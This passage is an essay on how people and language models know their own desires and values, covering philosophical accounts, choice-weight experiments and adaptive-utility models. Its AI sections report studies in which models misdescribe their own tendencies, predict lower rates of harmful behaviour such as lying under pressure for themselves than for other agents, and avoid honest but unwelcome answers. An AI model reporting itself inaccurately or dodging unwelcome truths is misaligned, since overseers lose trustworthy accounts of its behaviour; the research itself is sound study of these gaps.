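Lawlor guesses that desires produce such images because many needs and attitudes compete for a person's attention, and vivid pictures and coherent stories are good at holding it. A desire that causes them is more likely to influence the person's plans, and so more likely to be satisfied. That would explain why the images can feel like messages although nobody is sending them. The proposal is speculative, as Lawlor says, but the method needs something like it, because Katherine could learn nothing about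 her desires from images and pangs if desires did not regularly cause them.

Quassim Cassam, in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, extends the account to ordinary wants. A diner orders a glass of champagne and immediately realizes that he actually wants a vodka martini. He may have changed his mind, or his reaction may show what he wanted all along. Katja Grace (2016), in *How do we know our own desires?*, describes feeling a longing without knowing what it is for. She guesses that she is thirsty, imagines drinking water, and sees whether that appeals before moving on to the next guess. At other times she seems to know immediately what she wants, and she wonders whether she is just making the same guesses more skilfully. Cassam thinks people do still infer what they want in such easy cases, often too fast to notice, and that these cases differ from Katherine's only in degree.

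The weakest step is testing an answer by trying to live with it. Lawlor herself says that being able to live with an answer is no sure sign that it is correct. Not knowing what they want makes some people so anxious that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it. They feel relief, but they would have felt it with any answer. Others can never settle on an answer, because some more complex desire might always explain the same feelings. A woman who puts the question off for long enough will feel pressure to find an answer that fits what she has done, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". Even the change in Katherine's images is ambiguous. Hope and planning might follow from having identified a desire, from having made a decision, or, on views where judging that you want something can make it true, from having just created the desire.

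### Where the errors enter

Neither method, as its defenders state it, separates what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. Byrne's rule would lead the law student in the earlier example to believe, correctly, that she wants to practise law, but she is mistaken about why. To get from the rule to her values, she would also have to ask what is desirable about being a lawyer. She might answer that the work is interesting and useful, and leave out her father's admiration, which is what attracts her. So a person with a false view of what is good about an option can be right that she wants it but wrong about her values. If the view is false in a more ordinary way, say because the sushi bar has changed its chef, she is usually right about what she wants, though she will be disappointed when she goes.

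A second kind of error begins with other people's opinions. A person can come to believe that something is desirable because everyone says so, without wanting it herself. Ashwell's patient doesn't mistake her dentist's advice for a wish to floss, but she has floss in the bathroom and can see that she isn't using it. A grand wedding or a partnership in a law firm may be years away, so someone who has come to believe that such things are desirable can apply Byrne's rule to them for a long time without passing up a chance to have them. This may be why Byrne grants that people could reasonably question whether an office worker really wants to become chief executive, while they would hardly ever question whether he wants tea. Inferring causes doesn't remove the problem, because the words "have another" could come from Katherine's own desire or from what her mother says at every visit.

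Judgments of value can also become outdated. Roche notes that people often answer from an earlier judgment without reconsidering it, and that this judgment may no longer match what they want. So the self-described city person can apply Byrne's rule correctly and still get the wrong result.

People using Lawlor's method typically go wrong by attributing a feeling to the wrong cause. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam writes that the evidence that leads Katherine to conclude that she wants another child "might in fact be evidence of something else". How she interprets each feeling also depends on how she interprets the others. The pang she felt at her acquaintance's news is evidence that she wants a baby if it was envy, but it could have been sadness that her own son is growing up. Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, adds that a person can mistake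 a general malaise for a desire. Nothing in particular would relieve the malaise, so whatever she decides she wants will turn out not to be what she was missing. Cassam also lists the wish to think well of oneself among the obstacles to self-knowledge. A person will more readily attribute her restlessness to ambition than to envy of her sister.

Finally, people test their wants against imagined scenes, and the scenes can be inaccurate. Katherine enjoys imagining the night feedings, but she does so during the day, after a night's sleep. Marcus describes a subtler failure, in which a person imagines the situation correctly but is wrong about her own response. For example, someone longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable, although the star behaves just as she expected. Marcus attributes many such failures to lack of exposure. A person who would be happiest as a poet may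 choose philosophy because nothing in her experience helps her imagine life as a poet.

Marcus says that in these cases the person never really wanted the thing. He writes only about desires connected with pleasure, and he holds that a person knows such a desire when getting the object brings the pleasure she anticipated. But, as with the definition of wanting as a forecast of enjoyment, it seems more natural to say that she did want the affair and was wrong about what it would be like. The inaccurate scene leads to an error about her values only if she then uses it as evidence of them. The law student might do so if she imagined that her father already admired her and asked whether law still appealed to her. That is a good test, but the reliability of the answer depends on how accurately she imagines the situation.

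Marcus points out that errors about what one wants are ordinary. If someone sincerely denies holding a belief that she in fact holds, we look for a special explanation, such as repression. We need no such explanation when someone is wrong about what she wants, because she may only have imagined something badly.

### Whether an observer could do as well

People usually accept what others say about their own wants. Byrne distinguishes two kinds of access that could justify this. A person has *peculiar* access to her wants if she can learn about them in a way that nobody else can. She has *privileged* access if her beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's wants. A person can have one without the other. A man can tell that he is anxious without watching his own behaviour, and nobody else can do this, but his wife may still be the better judge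 of his moods.

Byrne's rule gives a person both kinds of access. If Jim judges that tea would be nice, he can conclude that he wants some, but not that his colleague Pam does. An observer who knows that Jim considers tea desirable can also infer that he probably wants it, but she first has to find out what he thinks of tea, whereas Jim only has to think about tea. This gives him a considerable advantage, but only where his wants follow his evaluations. If he has praised cycling every weekend for a year without ever going, a friend who has watched this may understand his wants better than he does.

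On Lawlor's account, the person reasons as an observer would but has more evidence. Only Katherine hears the words in her head and sees the newborn she imagines. Cassam accepts this and generalizes it. He argues that knowledge of one's own attitudes must rest on inference, on inner observation or on nothing, and he rejects the last two. He acknowledges that this argument is only as strong as the case against the alternatives, and Byrne offers a method whose premises are about restaurants rather than oneself. Peter Carruthers is sceptical for a different reason. In Roche's summary, he thinks people interpret their own attitudes with the same mental system they use to interpret other people. He also thinks this system has direct access to their own sensations and mental images, so even on his view they have some evidence that no observer has.

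The best case for knowing a want without interpreting oneself is a simple bodily want. Jared Peterson's *A Puzzle about Desire* (2017) describes a driver, Carson, whose car breaks down in the desert. After a long walk in the heat without water, Carson judges that he wants a drink, and it is hard to believe that he is interpreting himself or could easily be wrong. But Peterson argues that if a desire is a disposition to act, as many philosophers think, Carson would have to know how he would act in circumstances he hasn't yet met, and other people could predict that from his past behaviour about as well as he could. Peterson concludes that some desires are not dispositions but felt attractions, and that people know these by how they feel. Even if he is right, that would help more with thirst than with a career, which a person can pursue for years while feeling very little.

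Marcus gives a case in which an observer clearly knows more. Issa is hungry and can't tell what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her she wants ice cream, because whenever she has asked this before, she has been glad if she ate ice cream and has regretted eating anything else. Issa believes him and heads for the freezer. Marcus says she still lacks something she would have if she had woken at night craving ice cream. She is following Rudy's advice about what will please her, and the thought of ice cream doesn't yet move her. He makes the same complaint about Byrne and Lawlor, since someone who infers that she wants ice cream is no closer to craving it than Issa is. This shows that an inferred want feels different and motivates differently, but not that the person with the craving is more likely to be right. Someone can crave ice cream at midnight and find after eating some that she was lonely,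 and Rudy, who has seen this happen before, might have told her so.

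## How accurately people and language models report their own values

Rudy was a better judge of what Issa wanted than Issa was. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how common such cases are by comparing what people report about their choices with what the choices suggest. The first results cast doubt on the accuracy of these reports.

### The early case against self-knowledge

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people often misreport the reasons for their choices. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in a 2014 review that position may not have been the shoppers' reason. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever it seemed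 at least as good as the others, in which case they were choosing by apparent quality. Even if shoppers were wrong about why they chose a particular pair, they could still be right that they wanted good stockings.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the switches, and many defended a choice they had not made. In a follow-up published in 2014, people who saw the same pairs again became more likely to pick the face they had mistakenly defended, so explanations that were false when given seem to have become truer afterwards.

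The dormitory study described earlier belongs to a third line of research, on how badly people predict their own enjoyment. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error came from mismatched questions. People first predicted how they would feel *about* an event and later reported how they felt in general, when the event was no longer on their minds. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings when the two questions match.

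### Working back from choices to weights

None of these studies measured how much each consideration mattered to a person and compared that with her own estimate. Another method, which dates back to around 1970 and which researchers have since refined, does this in four steps:

1. A person makes a series of choices between options that differ on the same attributes, such as the size of a home and how quiet it is.
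2. The researchers calculate how much weight she must have given each attribute to choose as she did.
3. She reports the weights she thinks she used.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of weights.

The second step is easiest to see with two attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman chooses a home with size 0.8 and quiet 0.3 over one with size 0.4 and quiet 0.6. If she adds up the weighted scores, and *s* and *q* are her weights on size and quiet, then

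0.8*s* + 0.3*q* > 0.4*s* + 0.6*q*, so *s* > 0.75*q*.

Next she turns down a home with size 0.5 and quiet 0.2 for one with size 0.3 and quiet 0.6. This means 0.5*s* + 0.2*q* < 0.3*s* + 0.6*q*, so *s* < 2*q*. After two choices we know that size matters to her between 0.75 and 2 times as much as quiet, and further choices will narrow the range.

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so researchers replace the strict inequalities with probabilities. A common formula is

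probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V_A and V_B are the weighted totals for the two options. The further ahead A is, the more likely she is to choose it. A computer then finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable.

Researchers usually summarize the comparison as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the reported weights rise in an exact straight line with the recovered ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

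### People choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 American adults. In the first three, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

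Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs every attribute, which made people who used shortcuts seem to lack self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: basing a choice on a single attribute, giving equal weight to everything one cares about, and considering which home is bigger but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used none of these.

The average correlation between a person's reported and recovered weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with only 17% expected from guessing.

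Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The experts underestimated it, with a mean prediction of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the same experts predicted almost exactly how many people would identify their shortcuts.

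The last two studies tested whether an outsider could do as well as the choosers. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57, though the choosers were offered no bonus. So the choosers knew something about their weights that a motivated observer could not get from their choices.

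Morris and colleagues think this extra knowledge probably comes from introspection, but they do not claim to have proved it. A chooser might instead remember looking for a flat last year, or have a theory about herself that happens to be right. The evidence counts against these explanations, because people with more experience of renting or watching films were no more accurate, and observers were no better at judging people of similar background to their own. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

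### Lower scores from other tests

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports lower figures from a similar method, called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. Participants made 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much each had counted. In the first study, 239 people did this twice, at least a day apart. The correlation between the weights they stated and those recovered from their choices was 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second. In another study, 825 people chose among jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges, and the average correlation was between 0.48 and 0.51 in each area.

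The two teams' figures are closer than they look, because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so a participant scored well if she knew that size mattered more to her than the kitchen did, even if that is true of most people. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with each other on one attribute at a time. This is harder, because a participant who says commuting time matters more to her than other people say it matters to them has to be right about that difference to score well.

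Weights estimated from 14 choices are also very noisy. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, the correlations between stated and estimated weights were only 0.59 to 0.65. In three of the four areas, the difference between the simulated and real participants' correlations was small enough to be due to chance, although other measures did distinguish the two groups.

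Another of their results suggests that self-reports are useful in practice. The weights people stated on the first day correctly predicted 81.5% of their choices between homes on the second day, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. The weights inferred from their first-day choices did only slightly better, at 83.6%.

By contrast, the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026) found little evidence that people report their values accurately. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes. The attribute they named as most important matched the one their choices suggested was most important for only 12.9% of them, barely more than the 11.1% expected from guessing. Food may be harder to introspect about than housing. But Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's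 weights accurately, and more than half of Farber's participants showed no systematic strategy. The mismatch may therefore come as much from errors in the estimated weights as from errors in the reports.

### From weights to liking

A person can know what she looks for in a song and still enjoy another song more than the one she picks. In Cash and Oppenheimer's third study, 220 people chose among songs described only by tempo, length, danceability and similar attributes. They then listened to three real songs that matched the options in one of those choices. Excluding ties, only 40% most enjoyed the song they had picked, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who knew better how much weight they gave each attribute were not significantly more likely to have picked their favourite, but when they missed it, they tended to miss by less. The low success rate is surely due in part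 to the tune being missing from the list of attributes.

Paul Eastwick and colleagues ran a much larger test of stated ideals in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2025). More than 10,000 people in 43 countries rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner. They felt more positively about real people who fitted their ideals, but the effect was modest, at about 0.19 on a scale like that of a correlation. It fell to 0.11 once the researchers accounted for nearly everyone wanting some traits, such as kindness. Both men and women underestimated how much looks mattered to them, especially women.

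Few experiments have compared people's general values with their decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares decisions in everyday dilemmas with answers to a standard questionnaire on values such as achievement, tradition and benevolence. The correlation was 0.41 in people and 0.32 in ten language models. The correlation can be low even if people report their values accurately. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition may face a dilemma that barely involves it, or may fail to act on that value.

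### Language models with preferences chosen by researchers

Researchers can choose a language model's preferences themselves, whereas in all the human studies they have to estimate people's preferences from their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condominium, and gave each one random weights on five attributes. They then trained the models on 50 example choices per shopper without showing them the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess his tastes.

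After training, the models' choices in new cases largely matched the weights they had been trained on. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the training. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the models could not have worked out the answers by looking back at their choices.

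Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Accuracy also improved from below 0.5 to about 0.7 for new characters whose tastes the researchers had not altered. This suggests the models had learned something more general than a list of answers.

Jan Betley and colleagues had done a simpler version earlier in 2025, in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained models on examples of broad tendencies, such as taking risks. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way answered that it was risk-seeking when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

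It is less clear how the models do this. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also store a fact in the model, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it could report without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats the question as open.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on models whose inner workings they could inspect. Their largest model learned to choose according to the instilled weights before it learned to describe its preferences accurately. When they first tested it during training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later point in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model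 to give reports. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the later, accurate version, information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms that put things into words can use this information only if it appears early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model. It reported its preferences much better than when they trained later layers as well. In 32 matched pairs of models, the parts that drove choices and the parts that drove reports also overlapped more when the reports were accurate. This is some evidence that an accurate report draws on the same information as the choice, at least in this narrow task.

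In all of these weight experiments, the preferences belong to a character the model is imitating. The results are evidence about whether a model can describe a pattern of choice it has learned, not about whether it wants anything for its own sake.

### Models' own tendencies

Language models also have tendencies that nobody chose for them, and they describe these less well. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages and name the attribute that mattered most. Attribute weights estimated from earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the models were fairly consistent. But the models named the attribute that mattered most according to these weights in only 61% of cases. Many of the mismatches were near-ties. To check the rest, Freedman and Toni removed information about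 one attribute at a time. In cases of mismatch, removing the attribute that mattered most according to the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions. A model read a patient's details and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. It separately estimated how likely the illness was. From its decisions and estimates, the researchers calculated how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would have to be for the decisions to make sense. They also asked the model directly how bad each one was. The table shows how many of the model's decisions are consistent with the calculated values and how many with the stated ones.

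| Model | Costs it stated | Costs recovered from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The recovered costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to these same decisions. That might explain the small gap for Llama, but it is unlikely to explain the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The researchers also found that the models deferred less when the prompt included a probability of illness, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. This changed the recovered costs, so a model may have no single set of costs to report.

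The most pessimistic results come from asking models to predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of tests covering behaviours such as bias and lying under pressure. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict that rate for different subjects. Across all the tests, predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour better (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35). For harmful behaviours, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points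 lower than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general.

Morris and colleagues found that people knew better than observers how much each factor had mattered in their own choices. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage for models, but their models had to predict how often they would give in to pressure. That is harder than recalling what mattered in a choice, and people might do badly at it too. Models' descriptions of their own personalities also don't always match their behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words.

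Some apparent misreporting arises when a model has to choose an answer but has no settled preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values they favoured in specific dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, the two rankings agreed much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the same answers were allowed in the dilemmas, many models made so few definite choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below. People can also seem to contradict themselves when an experimenter asks them to rank two bets and they have no real preference between them.

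A choice in an imaginary dilemma also has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, note that most earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer, so they made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues measured choices rather than self-reports, but their results suggest that newer models have more definite preferences, which they could report correctly or incorrectly.

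### Limits of small, repeated choices

Someone who can say how much she cares about kitchens may still be wrong about what she wants from life. In these experiments, people make dozens of similar choices within an hour, see every attribute in a table, and answer questions while the choices are fresh. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when they aren't laid out like this. By contrast, a person chooses a career once or twice, and may not find out for years whether it suits her.

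The experimenter also supplies the list of attributes, and nobody would think to include admiration from the law student's father. The weights also don't show whether a woman wants a quiet home for its own sake or only because she sleeps badly. These experiments therefore measure how well people know their preferences, and only indirectly how well they know their values.

Finally, a report can change the choices that later seem to confirm it, as defending the wrong photograph did. In most of these studies people reported their weights after choosing, so the reports could not have affected the choices. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants chose again after reporting, and their weights matched their reports no better the second time, so a single questionnaire probably has little effect over a day. Language models seem hard to influence in this way too. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's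 own ranking of values into its instructions, and its choices often moved further from the ranking. Training has more effect. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so its new self-description partly fitted the model as it was before the training. Reporting could have a much larger effect on a person who has told her family for ten years that she wants to be a lawyer. By then she has chosen her courses and friends accordingly, and an observer would find that her choices matched her words.

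## How an agent that reasons correctly can stay wrong about its values

An agent can reason carefully and still be wrong about its values. How much harm the error does depends on how the agent uses its values to make choices.

A stored-utility agent keeps a table of what each option is worth to it and picks the option with the highest expected value. It stores its description of itself separately. Suppose a lawyer's table gives a year of law a value of 5 and a year of music a value of 8, but she believes she prefers law. When an orchestra offers her a job, she takes it, to her surprise. Her error affects what she says about her preferences rather than which job she picks, though it can do harm indirectly. A friend looking for work on her behalf will look for jobs in law, and she may sign a ten-year lease on an office because she expects to stay in law. The language model that could choose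 by its instilled preferences before it could report them was roughly this sort of agent for a while.

An adaptive agent has no table to consult. It has only beliefs about what its options are worth to it, and it chooses by those beliefs, so a false one can cost it what it wants. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a theory of such agents in 1975 under the name adaptive utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, defines it by adding a variable θ, the agent's "state of mind", which stands for the truth about its preferences. If u(r|θ) is the utility of a result r when θ is the truth, then

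adaptive utility of r = Σ P(θ) × u(r|θ),

where the sum runs over every θ that the agent thinks possible. The agent can't choose θ. It can only learn about it by Bayesian updating, and as it learns, its adaptive utilities change while its true preferences stay the same. The definition also assumes that one can compare utilities across different values of θ, which is easy to stipulate in an example and harder to justify in general.

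### The lawyer who never tries music

Suppose the lawyer is now an adaptive agent with ten working years left. She knows that a year of law is worth 5 to her. A year of music is worth either 8 or 2, and trying it for a year would show her which. Her friends play in orchestras, so she already knows about the pay, the travel and the rehearsals. She is unsure only how much she would value that life for its own sake, and her credence that a year of music is worth 8 is 0.05.

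A trial year has an expected value of 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.3, which is 2.7 less than a year of law. If music turns out to be worth 8, she will stay with it and gain 3 in each later year. If not, she will go back to law. The trial therefore has an expected gain of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for each later year. Nine years would remain, so the total expected gain is 1.35, half of the 2.7 she would expect to lose in the trial year, and she stays in law. Each year after that, she has no new evidence and less time in which to use any, so the case for a trial keeps weakening until she retires. If music was worth 8 to her all along, she has lost 30 units of value over the ten years without making a mistake in reasoning.

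More generally, if her credence is *p* and *n* years remain after the trial, the trial costs 3 − 6*p* and gains 3*pn*, so it is worth making when

*p* > 1 / (*n* + 2).

With nine later years, she needs a credence of more than 1/11, or about 0.09. At a credence of 0.05, she would need more than eighteen later years. A twenty-five-year-old colleague with the same doubts and forty years ahead of her should try music.

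People ordinarily say they believe something when they are 95% sure of it. In that sense, the older lawyer falsely believes that she would value music less than law, even though she allowed a 5% chance that music suited her. If believing something requires certainty, she has no false belief and only took a risk that turned out badly.

Her policy is also good. If a hundred lawyers were in her position and their credences were accurate, music would be worth 8 to five of them. If all hundred tried it, those five would gain a total of 150 units over the ten years, but the other ninety-five would lose a total of 285 in the trial year. The lawyers do better on average if nobody tries it, although five of them then stay wrong about what music is worth to them for the rest of their careers.

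Errors of this sort become likely when there are many untried options. Suppose the lawyer gives each of twenty careers the same 0.05 chance of being worth 8 to her, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is worth 8 is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Her confidence about each career is justified, and so is her decision not to try any, but she is probably wrong about at least one.

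Houlding points out that adaptive utility gives the same advice as the ordinary theory for a single choice. A lawyer who is certain that music is worth 2.3 to her would make the same one-off choices as the lawyer who is unsure whether it is worth 8 or 2. Their choices differ only when a choice now can inform a later one. With forty years ahead, the uncertain lawyer would give up a year's satisfaction to try music, but the certain one would not. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) treats early exploration of this kind as an investment in information.

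There is some evidence that people do invest in this way. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane used three years of data on purchases of liquid detergent by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers sometimes buy an unfamiliar brand to learn about it fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently seems best. But those shoppers were mainly unsure how well a detergent would clean, which is uncertainty about the world. Houlding also argues that nobody would test-drive a car if buyers already knew their preferences, but a test drive also shows them how the car steers. In most trials, people learn about both the option and themselves, which is why the example gave the lawyer so many musical friends.

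### Bad starting points and misread feelings

In the example so far, the lawyer's 0.05 was a sensible estimate. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that, because it governs how an agent revises its credences and barely constrains where they should start. Suppose music is in fact worth 8 to half the people with her history and temperament, but she began at 0.05 because her family considered it a hobby. All her calculations come out as before, but among a hundred lawyers like her, fifty now miss the better career instead of five.

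Free evidence can rescue her. Say a friend takes her to sing in a choir for an evening, and she knows that people who would value music at 8 have a 60% chance of being moved by this, against 20% for everyone else. If she is moved, her credence rises to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 0.14,

which is above the threshold of 0.09, so she should take the trial year. However, even if music is worth 8 to her, there is a 40% chance that the evening leaves her cold. Her credence then falls to about 0.026, and she ends up more wrong than before through bad luck. No evening could help a lawyer who started with a credence of zero, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

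More evidence usually corrects a bad starting point if the agent interprets it properly, but it makes things worse if she misreads what a feeling indicates. Suppose the lawyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that music is worth 8 to her rather than 2, and plays in a few amateur concerts. She is anxious before each one. She believes anxiety is four times as likely if music is worth 2 to her as if it is worth 8, when performers who love music are just as anxious as the rest. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, and her credence that music is worth 8 drops to 0.2 after one concert, about 0.06 after two and about 0.015 after three, although she has learned nothing about her values.

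De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, states that a learner who doesn't know its true values will converge on the truth about them if that truth is among the possibilities it considers and its evidence does not systematically mislead. His example of failure is an agent that values healthy eating but gets its signal from sugar, so it never learns what it values, however long it eats.

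The lawyer could in principle be unsure what anxiety indicates and learn that as well. She would need cases where she knew both how anxious someone was and how much that person valued music. She can get these from other musicians if their feelings work like hers. She can't get them from her own experience alone, because she is still trying to find out what she values.

### Felt reward as evidence

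A year of music was supposed to show the lawyer what music is worth to her, but the example didn't explain how. More facts about orchestras wouldn't show her this, since two people can agree on all of those facts and still want different things. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that the missing evidence is felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust.

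In one example, a man eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Next he hears that they are very healthy. This produces no particular feeling, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate by ordinary inference. Finally, he reflects that his automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth would have made him feel disgusted whatever he valued, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

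The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. If the pavement is wet, it probably rained, but less probably once one learns that the sprinkler was on. To put numbers on the disgust, suppose the man begins with a credence of 0.2 that eating larvae really goes against his values, in which case he is sure to feel disgust. He also gives a 0.5 chance, independent of his values, to his having an insect reflex, which would cause disgust 80% of the time. If eating larvae does not offend his values, the chance of disgust is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When he feels it, his credence rises to

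0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.52 ≈ 0.38.

Now he becomes certain that he has the reflex. The chance of disgust without any real objection goes up from 0.4 to 0.8, and his credence falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.84 ≈ 0.24.

He is now nearly back where he started. If he had instead learned that he has no such reflex, he would have had to conclude that he really does object to eating larvae, because nothing else in the example could have caused his disgust.

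De Font-Reaulx reaches a similar view from reinforcement learning. In the textbook model, the reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximize. He separates these roles and treats a reward signal as evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. This explains why a person needn't want to spend her life pressing a button that produces pleasure. If she knows where the pleasure comes from, she can discount the pleasure as she would an optical illusion. A drawback of his view is that it takes every motivation to aim at basic value and nothing to be simply an end or simply a means. The law student's question, whether she wants law for its own sake or for her father's approval, would then need restating.

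One objection to the proposal concerns pleasures that a person doesn't endorse. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay imagined a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to, and so avoids it. It is unclear whether he values hurting people a little but kindness more, or doesn't value hurting people at all. The reply was that the sadist can explain the pleasure away, like the disgust at larvae. He knows that his brain is wired to produce it, so it is weak evidence about his values.

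This reply is weaker than it looks, because if being wired in were enough to disqualify a feeling, very little evidence would be left. The pleasure of a warm meal is wired in too, and so, presumably, is some of what a parent feels on picking up a crying child. As with the drug rush, whether a person dismisses the feeling seems to depend on attitudes he already has. A second diner might regard the aversion to insects as one of his values. Even if both diners felt identical disgust and updated without error, they would reach opposite conclusions. Further meals wouldn't resolve their disagreement, since they disagree about how to interpret the feeling.

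Upbringing makes the distinction even harder to draw. In the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a commenter imagines a small child who learns from playmates with a puritan work ethic to feel good about doing dutiful work. If her parents had encouraged puzzles, she would have learned to enjoy a flash of insight instead. Her feelings are good evidence of what she came to value, but she may reasonably wonder whether to be loyal to it.

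The other objection is that a person might be able to redesign her reward signal. Suppose someone's brain stops producing reward, so that nothing excites or disgusts her, and she receives a device for programming these reactions back in. She would probably use it to restore roughly what she had before. Her values would then determine her rewards, so the rewards could hardly be evidence about her values. Wentworth and Lorell reply by comparing her to the owner of a messaging app who rebuilds its wiped database from temporary copies. The database is still the authority on what the messages were, even if the copies had to stand in for it on one unusual occasion.

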